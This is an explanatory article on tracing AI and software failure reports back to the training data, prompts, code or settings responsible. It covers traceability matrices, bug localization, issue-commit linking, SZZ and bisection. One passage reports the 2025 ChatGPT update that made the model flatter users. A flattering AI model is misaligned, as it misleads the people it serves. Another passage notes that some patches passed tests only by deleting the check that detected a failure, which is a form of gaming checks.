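# Tracing Reports of AI Failures to the Training Data, Code or Configuration Responsible

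## What does it mean to trace a failure report to its cause?

Tracing an AI failure means working back from a description of what went wrong to the stored item that caused the failure. The description, or incident report, is usually in ordinary language. It may be a customer's complaint, an entry in a public database of AI incidents or a company's filing to a regulator. The stored item, which engineers call an artifact, may be a document in the training data, a scoring rule, a source file or a setting. Software engineers have spent decades linking bug reports to source code, partly by automatic methods. An AI product also contains code, but training shapes much of its behaviour, so an investigator has more kinds of artifact to check.

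Take an invented complaint to an online shop:

> I asked your chat assistant if I could send back a jacket I bought in the sale. It said yes, I had 60 days. Your warehouse refused it. Apparently sale items are final.

Many artifacts could have caused that answer, and the complaint alone doesn't show which one did. The model's training text may include an old copy of the shop's returns page, from a time when the 60 days applied to everything. Or the training text may never have included the shop's pages, and the model may have picked up 60 days from other shops' sites, where it is a common figure. Somebody may have written a training example in which a question about returns gets a cheerful yes. The scoring in a later stage of training may have favoured answers that customers liked. The standing instructions that the model receives may include the line "avoid saying no". The software around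 the model may also be responsible. Code that should fetch the current returns policy may have fetched last year's, or a setting may have sent short questions to a cheaper model that never receives the policy.

### How developers build a chatbot

Pretraining comes first. The model starts as a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program runs the model on an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions.

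Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of example conversations, each with a response that the developers want it to imitate. Humans or existing models write those responses, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a faulty ChatGPT update. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each signal affects the model's behaviour.

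Whoever deploys the model adds serving code, the ordinary software that passes messages to the model, fetches documents for it and returns its replies. They also add a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation. The system prompt is part of the product's configuration, along with settings such as which version of the model handles which question. Changing the configuration requires no training.

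Each stage produces artifacts. Commercial developers keep most of theirs private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything from its training runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets, code, logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for a whole family of models.

| Stage | Artifacts it leaves | Published for Olmo 3 |
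|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text dataset, training code, checkpoints | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations, checkpoint | Dolci Think SFT |
| Preference tuning (an optional stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses) | Response pairs, checkpoint | Dolci Think DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, reward definitions and their weights, logs, checkpoint | Dolci Think RL and the OlmoRL code |
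| System prompt | Successive versions of the text | Outside the release |
| Serving | Source files, settings, commits (recorded sets of changes to the code, each with an author, a time and a message) | Outside the release |

This table leaves out two datasets that Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on between pretraining and fine-tuning. One had 100 billion tokens and was meant to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and the other consisted of long documents. They also distinguish a data pool, the cleaned text available for a stage, from a data mix, the text on which the model actually trained. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens. An old returns page that is in a pool but not in any of the mixes cannot directly explain the jacket answer.

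To identify a dataset, an investigator needs its provenance as well as its name. Provenance is the record of where the dataset came from and what people did to it. For one rerun of part of a smaller Olmo model's training, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) specifies the starting checkpoint by step number (1,907,359), the order of the 576 data files, and an exact version code for each later dataset.

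### Requirements traceability and the matrix

Software engineers began keeping records of this sort for a different purpose, to show that a finished system does what its customer asked. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do. In 1994 Gotel and Finkelstein noticed that the field had no common definition of requirements traceability and proposed "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to deployment and use. According to *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (Borg, 2012), a later literature review found that researchers cite this definition most. Safety standards for industrial equipment and cars require such records.

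Backward tracing leads from a requirement to its sources. Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, include stakeholders' reasons, hazards and regulations among these sources. Forward tracing leads from the requirement to the design, code and tests. If the shop requires its assistant to state the current returns policy, backward tracing might end at a consumer protection law, and forward tracing at the code that fetches the policy. A failure report starts at the opposite end from the sources, with deployment and use, so the investigator mostly traces backward. Once the investigator has found a suspect artifact, forward tracing shows what else depends on it.

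The usual way to store the relations is a traceability matrix, a table with requirements along one side and other artifacts along the other. A mark in a cell is a trace link, a recorded or inferred relation between two artifacts. For the shop it might look like this:

| Requirement | Policy-fetching code | System prompt | Returns test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the current returns policy | x | x | x |
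| Never promise a refund | | x | x |
| Reply in the customer's language | | x | |

Two of the rows hold several marks, and so do two of the columns. This is normal, because one requirement may need several artifacts and one artifact may serve several requirements. *R2Code* (2026) defines the links between a set of requirements R and a set of code entities C as a set L ⊆ R × C, which can contain any selection of the possible pairs. Two hundred requirements and a thousand files give 200,000 possible pairs, and each requirement can be linked to any number of files. Asking for *the* artifact behind a complaint therefore adds a restriction that the matrix doesn't have.

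### Recorded links and recovered links

People or tools record some links at the time of the work. For example, a developer types the number of a bug report into the message of the commit that fixes it, or fills in a field in a requirements tool. These links go stale easily. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without any warning from the traceability system, which stores the link separately from the code. Guo and colleagues write that even in regulated industries, engineers often create links late, as an afterthought for certification, which leaves the set of links incomplete and sometimes contradictory. *SoK* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 studies, calls the backlog "traceability debt".

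One remedy is to capture links automatically while people work. *Capturing Custom Link Semantics among Heterogeneous Artifacts and Tools* (Asuncion and Taylor, 2009) proposed a recorder that monitors keyboard and mouse events and links artifacts that a person opens together or one after another. The artifacts don't need to share any wording, so the recorder could connect a design document to a video of the meeting about it. The idea came from computational science, where software logs the provenance of data during an experiment. Asuncion and Taylor had built a tool but were still investigating how accurate its links were.

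The alternative, which most of the research studies, is link recovery, which infers missing links afterwards, usually by ranking candidate artifacts. A recovered link is an estimate, and to score it a researcher needs ground truth, a set of links already known to be correct. These are often links that developers recorded, so any gaps in their records are also gaps in the ground truth. Nearly half of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed concern documentation and source code. Their search terms for artifacts included requirements, commits, tests and bug reports, but not datasets or rewards.

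### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the search succeeds and the investigator says that some artifact is responsible for the failure. This can mean that the artifact introduced the fault, which makes it the origin. It can mean that the failure would not have happened without the artifact, which makes it a counterfactual cause. Or it can mean that somebody changed the artifact to make the failure stop, which makes it the fix location. People slide between these meanings without noticing, because in simple cases all three are the same line of code. Here are two lines from the shop's checkout where they are not:

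```
discount = get_discount(customer)
price = price * (100 - discount) / 100
```

The function `get_discount` comes from a library that another company maintains. For a customer with 20 percent off, it used to return 20, but after an update it returns 0.20. The shop's build is set to use the newest version of every library, so the update arrives overnight, and a 50-euro jacket that should cost 40 euros after the discount now costs 49.90.

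The origin is a commit in the library's history, which the shop's engineers may never see. The build setting is a counterfactual cause, because the customer would have paid 40 if the setting had kept the library at the old version. The fix location is the second line, which was correct when its author wrote it and had not changed since. An engineer changes it to `price * (1 - discount)`.

Engineers can establish a counterfactual cause by changing the suspected cause, running the system again and checking whether the failure disappears. Here an engineer reinstalls the old library, repeats the purchase and gets 40. Zeller bases his account of debugging on this idea in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*. He defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred, and argues that only an experiment can establish one. Reading code can reveal errors, and comparing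 a good run with a bad one can reveal anomalies, but these need not have produced the failure.

This definition admits too many causes. Without electricity, the customer would not have paid 49.90 either. Zeller therefore looks for the smallest difference between the actual run and the closest possible run that does not fail. This rules out electricity but may still leave several candidates. Either undoing the library's update or changing the build setting would have prevented the overcharge. If the library's maintainers announced the change in advance, they may say that the shop was at fault for not adapting. Zeller tells a similar story of a programmer who works around a library that its makers refuse to change, and concludes that where "the" error lies depends on whom one asks.

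Some bugs originate outside the project. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, manually reviewed 1,880 reports that an earlier dataset had listed as bugs in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project. For 11.3 percent of them, no change in the project's own history had introduced the bug. Another 29.1 percent were not bugs but requests for improvements and the like. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) gives the operating environment, changed requirements and third-party libraries as three usual sources of bugs from outside the project.

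SZZ, a popular algorithm for finding the origin of a bug, assumes that the last commit to touch the repaired lines introduced it. In the checkout example, SZZ would wrongly pick the commit that wrote the second line. The timing of a failure can also mislead. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) distinguishes the first commit at which a failure appears from the commit that introduced it. If the first build after the library update also included a new logo, the overcharging would seem to begin with the logo change.

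Engineers can agree on what causes a bug and still choose different places to fix it. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 12 participants, nearly all of them professional software engineers, were given 27 real bugs from two open-source programs. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis, typically pointing to three or four separate regions of code. Yet 18 of the 27 bugs had at least one correct fix that differed in concept from the original developer's. For instance, when a program tries to use memory that it never set up, one engineer might set up the memory and another might add a check that it exists. A tracing method that finds the right explanation can therefore still score badly when it is judged against the file that the original developer edited.

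The same experiment shows a limit of counterfactual tests. Of 290 patches, 97 percent made the failing test pass, but only 63 percent passed a code review. Some of the rejected patches removed only the symptom, for example by deleting the check that had detected the failure. A change that makes a failure disappear clearly affects it, but may still be a poor repair and reveal little about the cause.

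All of this also applies to AI systems, where the three places can be further apart. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT much more flattering to its users. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model. Its early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the behaviour. The first fix was therefore made in the system prompt, which OpenAI did not name as the origin. Restoring the old model removed all the training changes at once, so it could not show which of them had contributed.

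Counterfactual tests are also harder to run on a model. Zeller requires repeatable runs, but a chatbot usually picks at random among likely next tokens, so the same question can get different answers. To test the line "avoid saying no", the shop would have to ask about the sale jacket perhaps a hundred times with the line and a hundred times without it, then compare how often the assistant promises a refund. This would take an afternoon at most. Testing the old returns page in the pretraining data means training the model again without the page. Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including 47 days for pretraining and the stages just after it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at 2.75 million dollars. Nobody will pay that for one complaint, which is a large part of why researchers work on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training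 example contributed to a given behaviour.

Saved checkpoints reduce how much training must be rerun when the suspect text entered late in training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes a rerun that started from a checkpoint at the end of pretraining. It trained the model on the original sequence of text with substitutes at some positions, then applied the same later training to this model and a control.

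## How is a bug report linked to code?

Rerunning ordinary software takes far less computation than retraining a model, and software engineers have several ways to trace a bug report to code. Their research covers three separate tasks, which are easy to confuse because each links a bug report to some part of a code base.

In the shop's checkout example, a customer complains about paying 49.90 euros. Before the fault is repaired, bug localization helps an engineer decide where to look by ranking the source files by how likely they are to contain it. If the engineer then repairs the line but forgets to mention the complaint in the commit message, issue-commit linking finds the commit that fixed the issue. An issue can be any entry in a project's tracker, such as a bug report or a feature request. To learn how the fault got into the code, somebody has to find the bug-introducing commit. A fix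 contains no information about that commit, as Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) point out in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*.

Issue-commit linking works only after somebody has diagnosed the bug and committed a fix, so it can't help with a new report. It does supply data for the other two tasks. Zhou, Zhang and Lo (2012), in *Where should the Bugs be Fixed?*, tested a bug localization method called BugLocator only on bugs that developers had already fixed. They searched the change logs for bug numbers and treated the files modified by each fix as the correct answers. They therefore scored BugLocator on finding where a bug was fixed rather than where it originated.

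### Ranking files by shared words

Most bugs involve very few files. Rath (2022), in *Utilizing Traceable Software Artifacts to Improve Bug Localization*, cites a study of three projects in which 88 percent of 374 bugs involved at most two source files. The usual way to find those files among thousands is to treat the report as a search query and the source files as the documents to search.

A program first reduces the bug report and the code to comparable words. It splits the text into tokens and drops punctuation, common English words such as "the", and words that occur in all sorts of programs, such as `int`. It also splits compound names, so that `get_discount` becomes "get" and "discount", and reduces words to their stems, so that "computer" and "computing" count as the same term. It then ignores word order.

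Next, the program gives each term a weight in each file. A term should count for more if it occurs often in the file, and for less if it occurs in many files, since it then does little to tell them apart. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a term frequency (tf) by an inverse document frequency (idf). Rath uses this version:

```
tf(t, d) = 1 + log(f)     f = number of times term t occurs in file d
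idf(t)   = log(N / n)     N = number of files, n = number that contain t
w(t, d)  = tf(t, d) × idf(t)
```

A term that is absent from a file has weight 0 there. Each file is now a vector, a list with one weight for every term in the code base, and the report q becomes a vector in the same way. The program scores each file by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

```
sim(d, q) = [ sum over all t of w(t, d) × w(t, q) ] / ( |d| × |q| )
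```

Here |d| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score is 0 if the file and the report share no terms, and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions.

Suppose the customer writes "Wrong price for the jacket, my discount is missing", and the shop has only three files. The checkout file consists of the two lines quoted earlier, which contain "discount" three times, "price" twice and "customer" once, if the program drops "get" as too common. The newsletter code contains "discount", "customer" and "email" once each. The build settings contain "library", "version" and "newest" once each. "Wrong", "jacket" and "missing" occur in no file, so they drop out. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

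| Term | idf | Report | Checkout code | Newsletter code | Build settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| price | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.86 | 0 | 0 |
| discount | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0 |
| customer | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| email | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| library, version, newest | 1.10 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 each |
| **Similarity to report** | | | **0.98** | **0.11** | **0** |

For the checkout code, the sum is 1.10 × 1.86 + 0.41 × 0.85, or about 2.39. The report's vector has length 1.17 and the file's has length 2.09, and 2.39 / (1.17 × 2.09) is 0.98.

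The checkout code ranks first, and the engineer made the repair there. The build settings score zero, although keeping the old library version there would also have prevented the overcharge. This kind of ranking cannot connect a complaint to an artifact that shares no words with it, so all three files would have scored zero if the customer had written "you overcharged me".

Real reports are often more helpful. Zhou and colleagues give the example of bug 80720 in the Eclipse programming environment, titled "Pinned console does not remain on top". The fault was in `ConsoleView.java`, which is full of words like "pin", "console" and "display". The user had described the feature in much the same words as the programmers.

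### When the report and the code use different words

An early remedy for mismatched vocabulary was latent semantic indexing, which Marcus and Maletic applied in 2003 to linking documentation with source code. It starts from a table A with a row for each term and a column for each document, filled with weights like those above. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites the table as a product of three others. Keeping only the k strongest dimensions gives an approximation:

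```
A ≈ U_k × S_k × V_kᵀ
```

U_k describes the terms, V_k describes the documents and S_k holds the strength of each dimension. Because k is much smaller than the number of terms, terms that occur in similar contexts share dimensions. In Rath's example, "car" and "automobile" represent the same concept. The program projects the report and the files into this smaller space and compares them by cosine as before. In the shop example, "overcharged" might move close to "price" if enough of the indexed documents use the two words in similar contexts. A word that occurs in none of the documents still has no row in the table.

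BugLocator keeps TF-IDF and adds two other kinds of evidence, the first of which is file length. Plain cosine similarity tends to give short files higher scores, but long files tend to contain more bugs. In Eclipse 3.0, the largest 20 percent of files contained about 62 percent of the defects found before release. BugLocator therefore multiplies each similarity by 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the number of terms in the file, rescaled to run from 0 for the shortest file to 1 for the longest. The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 0.73, so at equal similarity the longest file scores 46 percent higher than the shortest.

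BugLocator also uses past bugs, on the assumption that developers tend to fix similar bugs in the same files. It compares the new report with the reports of every bug that developers have already fixed, and gives each file this score:

```
SimiScore(file) = sum over past bugs S fixed in that file of
                  similarity(new report, S) / (number of files changed to fix S)
```

If a past report has a similarity of 0.6 to the new one and its fix changed three files, it adds 0.2 to each file's past-bug score. BugLocator rescales this score and the text score to between 0 and 1, then takes their weighted average. Zhou and colleagues got the best results when the past-bug score had 20 to 30 percent of the weight.

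The history of past fixes can help a lot when the words in a bug report don't match those in the code. Developers fixed Eclipse bug 89014 in `BindingComparator.java`, which ranked 2,527th of 12,863 files by text score. They had fixed three similar bugs in that file before, and taking those fixes into account raised the file to seventh. This evidence isn't available for new projects or new kinds of failure.

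Newer methods replace word counts with embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Because the model is trained on large amounts of general text, it can relate "overcharged" to "price" even if the shop's files never use the two words together.

### Finding the commit that fixed an issue

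If the developer put the bug's number in the commit message, a program can link the two automatically, but some of these links can be wrong. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) gave each possible link two scores, one based on the message, for example whether it contains a word like "fixed", and one based on the bug's record, for example whether developers ever marked it as fixed. "Updated copyrights to 2004" gets zero on both, although a bug number 2004 existed. One Eclipse developer wrote "Fixed bug 53784" about a class file missing from an export, but bug 53784 was about something else, and the developer had probably meant 53284.

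On the hosting site GitHub, developers usually propose changes as pull requests, which maintainers can merge into the code. The usual way to claim that a pull request fixes an issue is to write "Fixes #" followed by the issue's number, but the change may not fix the issue even when the number is correct. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes a merged pull request whose author claims in this way to fix a report of slowness in a tool for testing language models, but also writes in the same place that it "does not fix the slowness in itself".

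When nobody recorded an issue number, link recovery has to work from the text, and current methods mostly do so in two steps. *Back to the Basics* (Huang, Widyasari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, EasyLink. For each issue, it considers all commits from the following year, because about 97 percent of the fixes in the 20 projects studied fell within that period. This leaves an average of about 1,530 wrong candidates per issue. An embedding model turns the issue and each commit message into a list of 384 numbers, and a search program retrieves the ten commits whose lists are closest to the issue's. A language model, GPT-4o, then ranks the ten messages by relevance to the issue, a step called reranking.

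Issue NETBEANS-803 illustrates why the second step is useful. It is a maintenance task for NetBeans, another programming environment, with the title "nb-javac 11 upgrade in NetBeans". The component nb-javac is a version of the Java compiler, and the issue asks developers to test version 11 and upload the updated files. These were the two closest commits:

| Commit message (shortened) | Distance to issue | Fixed the issue? |
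|---|---|---|
| Upload nb-javac module jars in update center [...] for jdk-12 | 0.5349 | No |
| Uptake nb-javac 11 jars for java tests runtime | 0.5674 | Yes |

The first message shares more words with the issue, including the names of the modules to update, but it concerns version 12. An embedding sums up a whole passage, so one differing number changes it only slightly. The language model receives both texts together, so it can compare the numbers directly, and it ranked the correct commit first.

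Reranking cannot recover a commit that the first step missed, so if the true fix is in eleventh place, GPT-4o never receives it. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines embeddings with a word-based search, because the two retrieve different commits. A commit's score is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. A commit that ranks third in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/70, or 0.030, which is higher than the 1/61, or 0.016, for a commit that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other.

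Morgan and colleagues also reranked with RCLinker, an older method that uses the time between issue and commit, whether the reporter and the committer are the same person, and which files changed, as well as text. It outperformed the language models they tried, which had only the issue text and the commit messages. Even if the shop's engineer writes a useless commit message, the commit's date and author may still help link it to the bug report.

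Retrieval followed by a language model also works for artifacts other than issues and commits. *LiSSA* (Fuchß, Hey and colleagues, 2025) uses it to link requirements to code, documentation to code, and documentation to architecture diagrams. The program can split documents into sentences and code into methods before it computes embeddings. For a diagram, it represents a component as text by filling in a template with the names of the component, its interfaces and its operations. It then retrieves the elements most similar to a given one, for instance the top 20, and asks the language model a separate yes-or-no question about whether each is related to it. If the model links any sentence in a requirement to any method in a file, the program links the requirement to the file.

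One advantage of yes-or-no questions over a ranking is that they can identify several trace links or none, while a ranking always puts a candidate first, even if nobody has fixed the bug. Mahmud and colleagues similarly let a language model answer "no fix" when it chooses among an issue's pull requests. They use ordinary code, not the model, to reject any pull request that maintainers did not merge. When the prompt allowed a rare exception to this rule, several models applied the exception far too often.

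### Searching the repository with an agent

Even the best comparison of a bug report's text with commit messages will miss some links. An early issue for the programming language Julia reported that multiplying a certain vector by itself gave 16i, an imaginary number, instead of 16. A developer committed a fix with a long message about complex numbers, but left a small part of the fix out of the commit. A second commit added the missing part with the message "missed a couple of unstaged changes", so any text comparison would rank the first commit as the better match.

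*LinkAnchor* (Akhavan, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the search for the commit linked to a bug report to an agent, a language model that can call other programs and decide its next step from the results. The model has 20 functions it can call to read the issue and its discussion, list a given author's commits, view the changes in a commit, or look up a function in the code as it stood at a particular time. It might list the people who took part in the discussion, go through their commits from that period and open the promising ones. It then returns one commit or stops without finding one. The median search took 23 seconds and cost about one US cent.

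LinkAnchor does not have to score every commit, and it can use evidence that EasyLink is not given, such as a comment in the discussion that names the fix. But by default it searches from a week before the issue was opened to a week after it was resolved, so it too assumes that somebody has dealt with the bug. When a series of commits fixes an issue, LinkAnchor returns only the last one, which completes the fix. For the Julia issue, this is the small follow-up, although the first commit contains nearly all of the reasoning.

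Huang and colleagues found that 17 percent of the issues in their data had more than one fixing commit. *LinkRank* (2026) criticises earlier link recovery methods for judging each issue-commit pair separately.

### Tracing a fix back to its origin

The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, starts from a fix already linked to a bug report. It compares the file before and after the fix to find the old lines that the fix changed or deleted. It then looks up the commit that last touched each of these lines in the version control system (in Git, with the command `git blame`). These commits are the candidates for having introduced the bug, and SZZ checks their dates against the date of the report.

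Śliwerski and colleagues work through an example fix to `Foo.java` for a bug reported on 3 April 2003. The fix changed lines 20 and 40 and deleted line 60. Line 20 dates from 12 February, line 40 from 23 May and line 60 from 10 June. The May and June commits came after the report, so they cannot have caused the failure. The likely origin is the February commit, which added a division by zero. SZZ keeps a commit made after the report only if it was itself an attempted fix, or if the fix for another bug also leads back to it and it came before that bug was reported.

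SZZ works only when the faulty code is in the lines that the fix replaced. If a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, there are no old lines to trace. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a developer renames a function but forgets to update some code that calls it. The fix corrects the call, so SZZ traces the history of the call instead of the renaming that caused the bug. The paper also cites a study of Linux in which the fixes for more than 13 percent of bug-introducing commits touched none of the files those commits had changed. Later variants of SZZ ignore changes in spacing and reorganisations of the code, but most still start from the repaired lines.

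Kondo and colleagues instead gave the coding agent Claude Code a repository and a fix, and had it search for the commit that introduced the bug. They first edited the messages of all 79 fixes, because each one named that commit. In about 80 percent of runs, the agent read lists of commits before it opened any individual change, and used the messages to decide which to open. It was more accurate than all ten versions of SZZ in the comparison. In the renaming example, a commit message that mentions the new name could lead the agent to the right commit, even though that commit never touched the repaired line.

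### Bisection

Unlike SZZ, which infers a bug's origin from the code's history alone, bisection runs the program and doesn't need a fix to start from. An engineer supplies a test that reproduces the failure, an old version that passes the test and a newer version that fails it. A bisection tool then tests the version halfway between them. If that version fails, the failure began in the earlier half of the commits; if it passes, the failure began in the later half. The tool repeats this on the half where the failure began until one commit is left.

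Bisection roughly halves the number of commits that could be responsible with each test. If there are 1,000 commits after the last good version, finding the one responsible takes ten tests. In general, bisecting n commits takes log₂(n) tests, rounded up, so a million commits would take 20. If it takes ten minutes to build and test a version, bisecting 1,000 commits takes an hour and 40 minutes, while testing them one after another could take nearly a week.

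The result is two versions, one that passes and one that fails, separated by a single commit. This is close to the smallest difference that Zeller looks for. It is also better evidence than SZZ can give, because somebody has seen the failure appear, although the commit may only have exposed an older fault.

Sometimes nobody can run the old versions or write a test. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) describe an agent that does the same halving search by reading the source code at each point and judging whether the bug is already there. They later found that a simpler agent, which chooses directly from a large set of candidate commits, did even better.

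Bisection also assumes that each test correctly shows whether a version has the bug. A single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, with no way to recover. This is a problem for chatbots, which may fail in only some conversations. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly promises a refund in 30 percent of conversations, and an engineer wants to find the system prompt edit that caused it. A bad version of the prompt would pass a one-conversation test 70 percent of the time. Testing each version with ten conversations would reduce that to about 3 percent, and ten rounds of bisection would still need only 100 conversations.

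The versions must also differ only in their commits. In the checkout example, the build setting fetches the newest version of the library each time. If the engineer rebuilds last month's checkout or any earlier version today, it gets the updated library and overcharges too. Bisection then has no good version to start from, which suggests that the cause lies outside the shop's own commits.

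## How often are links between reports and code correct?

The best current methods for finding the commit that fixed an issue rank a correct commit first for roughly 75 to 95 percent of issues, depending on the method and the test. Researchers call this share Precision@1. When several commits fixed an issue, ranking any of them first counts as a success.

Huang and colleagues, who designed EasyLink, compared it with three alternatives on 9,319 issues from 20 open-source projects:

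| Method | What it compares | Precision@1 | Correct commit in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EALink | Text and code, with a neural network trained on known links | 14.43% | 30.76% |
| Vector space model | Shared words | 46.59% | 70.94% |
| Embeddings alone | Meaning of the whole text | 64.03% | 85.35% |
| EasyLink | Embeddings, then reranking by GPT-4o | 75.91% | 85.35% |

EALink had been the most accurate deep-learning tool, yet it did much worse than the vector space model, which is the kind of word matching that ranked the checkout code first in the shop example. Since GPT-4o reranks only ten commits, EasyLink could not have scored above 85 percent. Where those ten included a correct commit, GPT-4o put one first about 89 percent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives EasyLink's Precision@1 as 75.03 percent, slightly below its table of results.)

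### Why earlier tests made the tools look better

EALink's designers reported a Precision@1 of 53.9 percent on six projects, and Huang and colleagues got almost the same result when they repeated the test. For each issue, the test included only 99 wrong commits, all taken from commits that developers had linked to other issues. In practice, a tool has to search every commit from the period, linked or not. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with all commits from the year after each issue was opened. The average number of wrong candidates per issue ranged from 179 in the smallest project to 6,097 in the largest, and EALink's Precision@1 on the same six projects fell to 28 percent.

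A simple calculation shows why the number of candidates matters so much. Suppose a tool ranks a given wrong commit above the right one only once in a thousand times, and suppose these errors are independent. With n wrong commits, the chance that the right one comes first is 0.999ⁿ:

| Wrong commits | Chance that the right commit comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 99 | 90.6% |
| 1,530 | 21.6% |

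Real errors are not independent, because a tool that wrongly links an issue to one commit tends to link it to similar commits too. Accuracy therefore still falls, but more slowly than in the table.

Some older studies made the task even easier. Several used equal numbers of right and wrong links, so random guessing would have been correct half the time. Others considered only commits made within seven days of an event such as the issue being opened or closed. Huang and colleagues found that only 59 percent of issues had a fix within seven days of being opened.

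Relative improvements are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Akhavan and colleagues report that their search agent, LinkAnchor, beats earlier tools by 41 to 714 percent on the share of issues with a correct top result. A tool that was right for 10 percent of issues could improve by 714 percent and still be wrong for almost one in five. An early version of their paper describes a more informative test. It used 120 randomly chosen GitHub issues that developers had resolved after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. LinkAnchor linked 107 of the issues (89 percent) correctly.

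### Dates, people and files

Metadata is information such as dates, authors and file names. Morgan and colleagues got the highest scores, and they got most of them with an older and much cheaper kind of model. RCLinker, which uses metadata as well as text, is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each link. The researchers gave it, GPT-5.1 and several other rerankers the same 20 candidate commits for each issue:

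| Dataset | Correct commit among the 20 | RCLinker, Precision@1 | GPT-5.1, Precision@1 | Hybrid-Linker, Precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyLink | 91.6% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 8.7% |
| BTLink | 96.8% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 20.1% |
| Apache | 97.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 16.2% |

RCLinker scored highest on two datasets, and GPT-5.1 led on the third by less than half a point. GPT-5.1 wasn't given dates or names, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with them.

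These scores can't be compared directly with EasyLink's 75.91 percent. Morgan and colleagues tested only the newest fifth of each project's issues, and their shortlists were twice as long. RCLinker was also trained on each project's older links, which a new project doesn't have. Most importantly for incident reports, Morgan and colleagues searched for candidates around the date developers closed the issue, as well as in the year after it was opened. An open incident has no closing date. Without that date, the search would have missed 8.4 percent of the correct links in the BTLink dataset and 5.9 percent in the Apache dataset before any ranking began.

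Metadata also made a large difference in an experiment in *LinkRank*. The measure there is F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links that the method proposes):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

On issues from PyTorch, a machine learning library, LinkRank reached an F1 of 49.8 percent using text alone. Adding six other features raised this to 76.4 percent. These features included the time between issue and commit, the size of the change, and the overlap between the files named in the issue and the files the commit changed. Without text, the six features reached 38.7 percent.

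Part of that gain probably comes from simply ruling out commits older than the issue. LinkRank's candidates include commits from up to a year before the first fix, and many of these must predate the issue. Comparing texts cannot exclude them. EasyLink discards such commits at the start, so it would gain less from the same information. LinkRank's candidates were also chosen using the dates of the known fixes, which nobody knows when a link is missing.

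Metadata does not guarantee correct links, either. *Automated Recovery of Issue-Commit Links Leveraging Both Textual and Non-textual Data* (Rostami Mazrae, Izadi and Heydarnoori, 2021) introduced Hybrid-Linker, which combines text with automatically recorded metadata. In Morgan and colleagues' test, reranking the shortlists with Hybrid-Linker gave worse results than leaving them unchanged, since they already had a correct commit first for 62 to 78 percent of issues.

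A model that has learned to use dates to find the commit that fixed a bug may also need retraining to find the commit that introduced it, because the fix almost always comes after the report and the bug's introduction normally comes before. For the overcharged customer, a program looking for the origin should favour changes made shortly before the purchase, which a program looking for the fix should ignore.

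### Matching a report with the code itself

Finding a fixing commit is easier than finding faulty code, partly because the commit comes with a message in ordinary language. *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of artifact pairs across 99 projects. The text model RoBERTa had an average F1 of 0.56 when linking issues to commits, but only 0.38 when linking requirements to code. The proportion of shared words was nearly six times as high for an issue and its own commit as for unrelated pairs, but only about twice as high for a requirement and its code.

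One example is a hospital system with a requirement about logging in. A file that sends email belongs to that requirement because one minor step in the login process sends a message. The requirement mentions email once and never mentions database operations, which make up most of the file.

The gap between ordinary language and code, to which Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty, seems to be only part of the explanation. In their results, pairs of requirements had an F1 of just 0.35, even though both were written in ordinary language. Issues and commit messages may be unusually easy to match because developers on the same project often write both, about the same piece of work.

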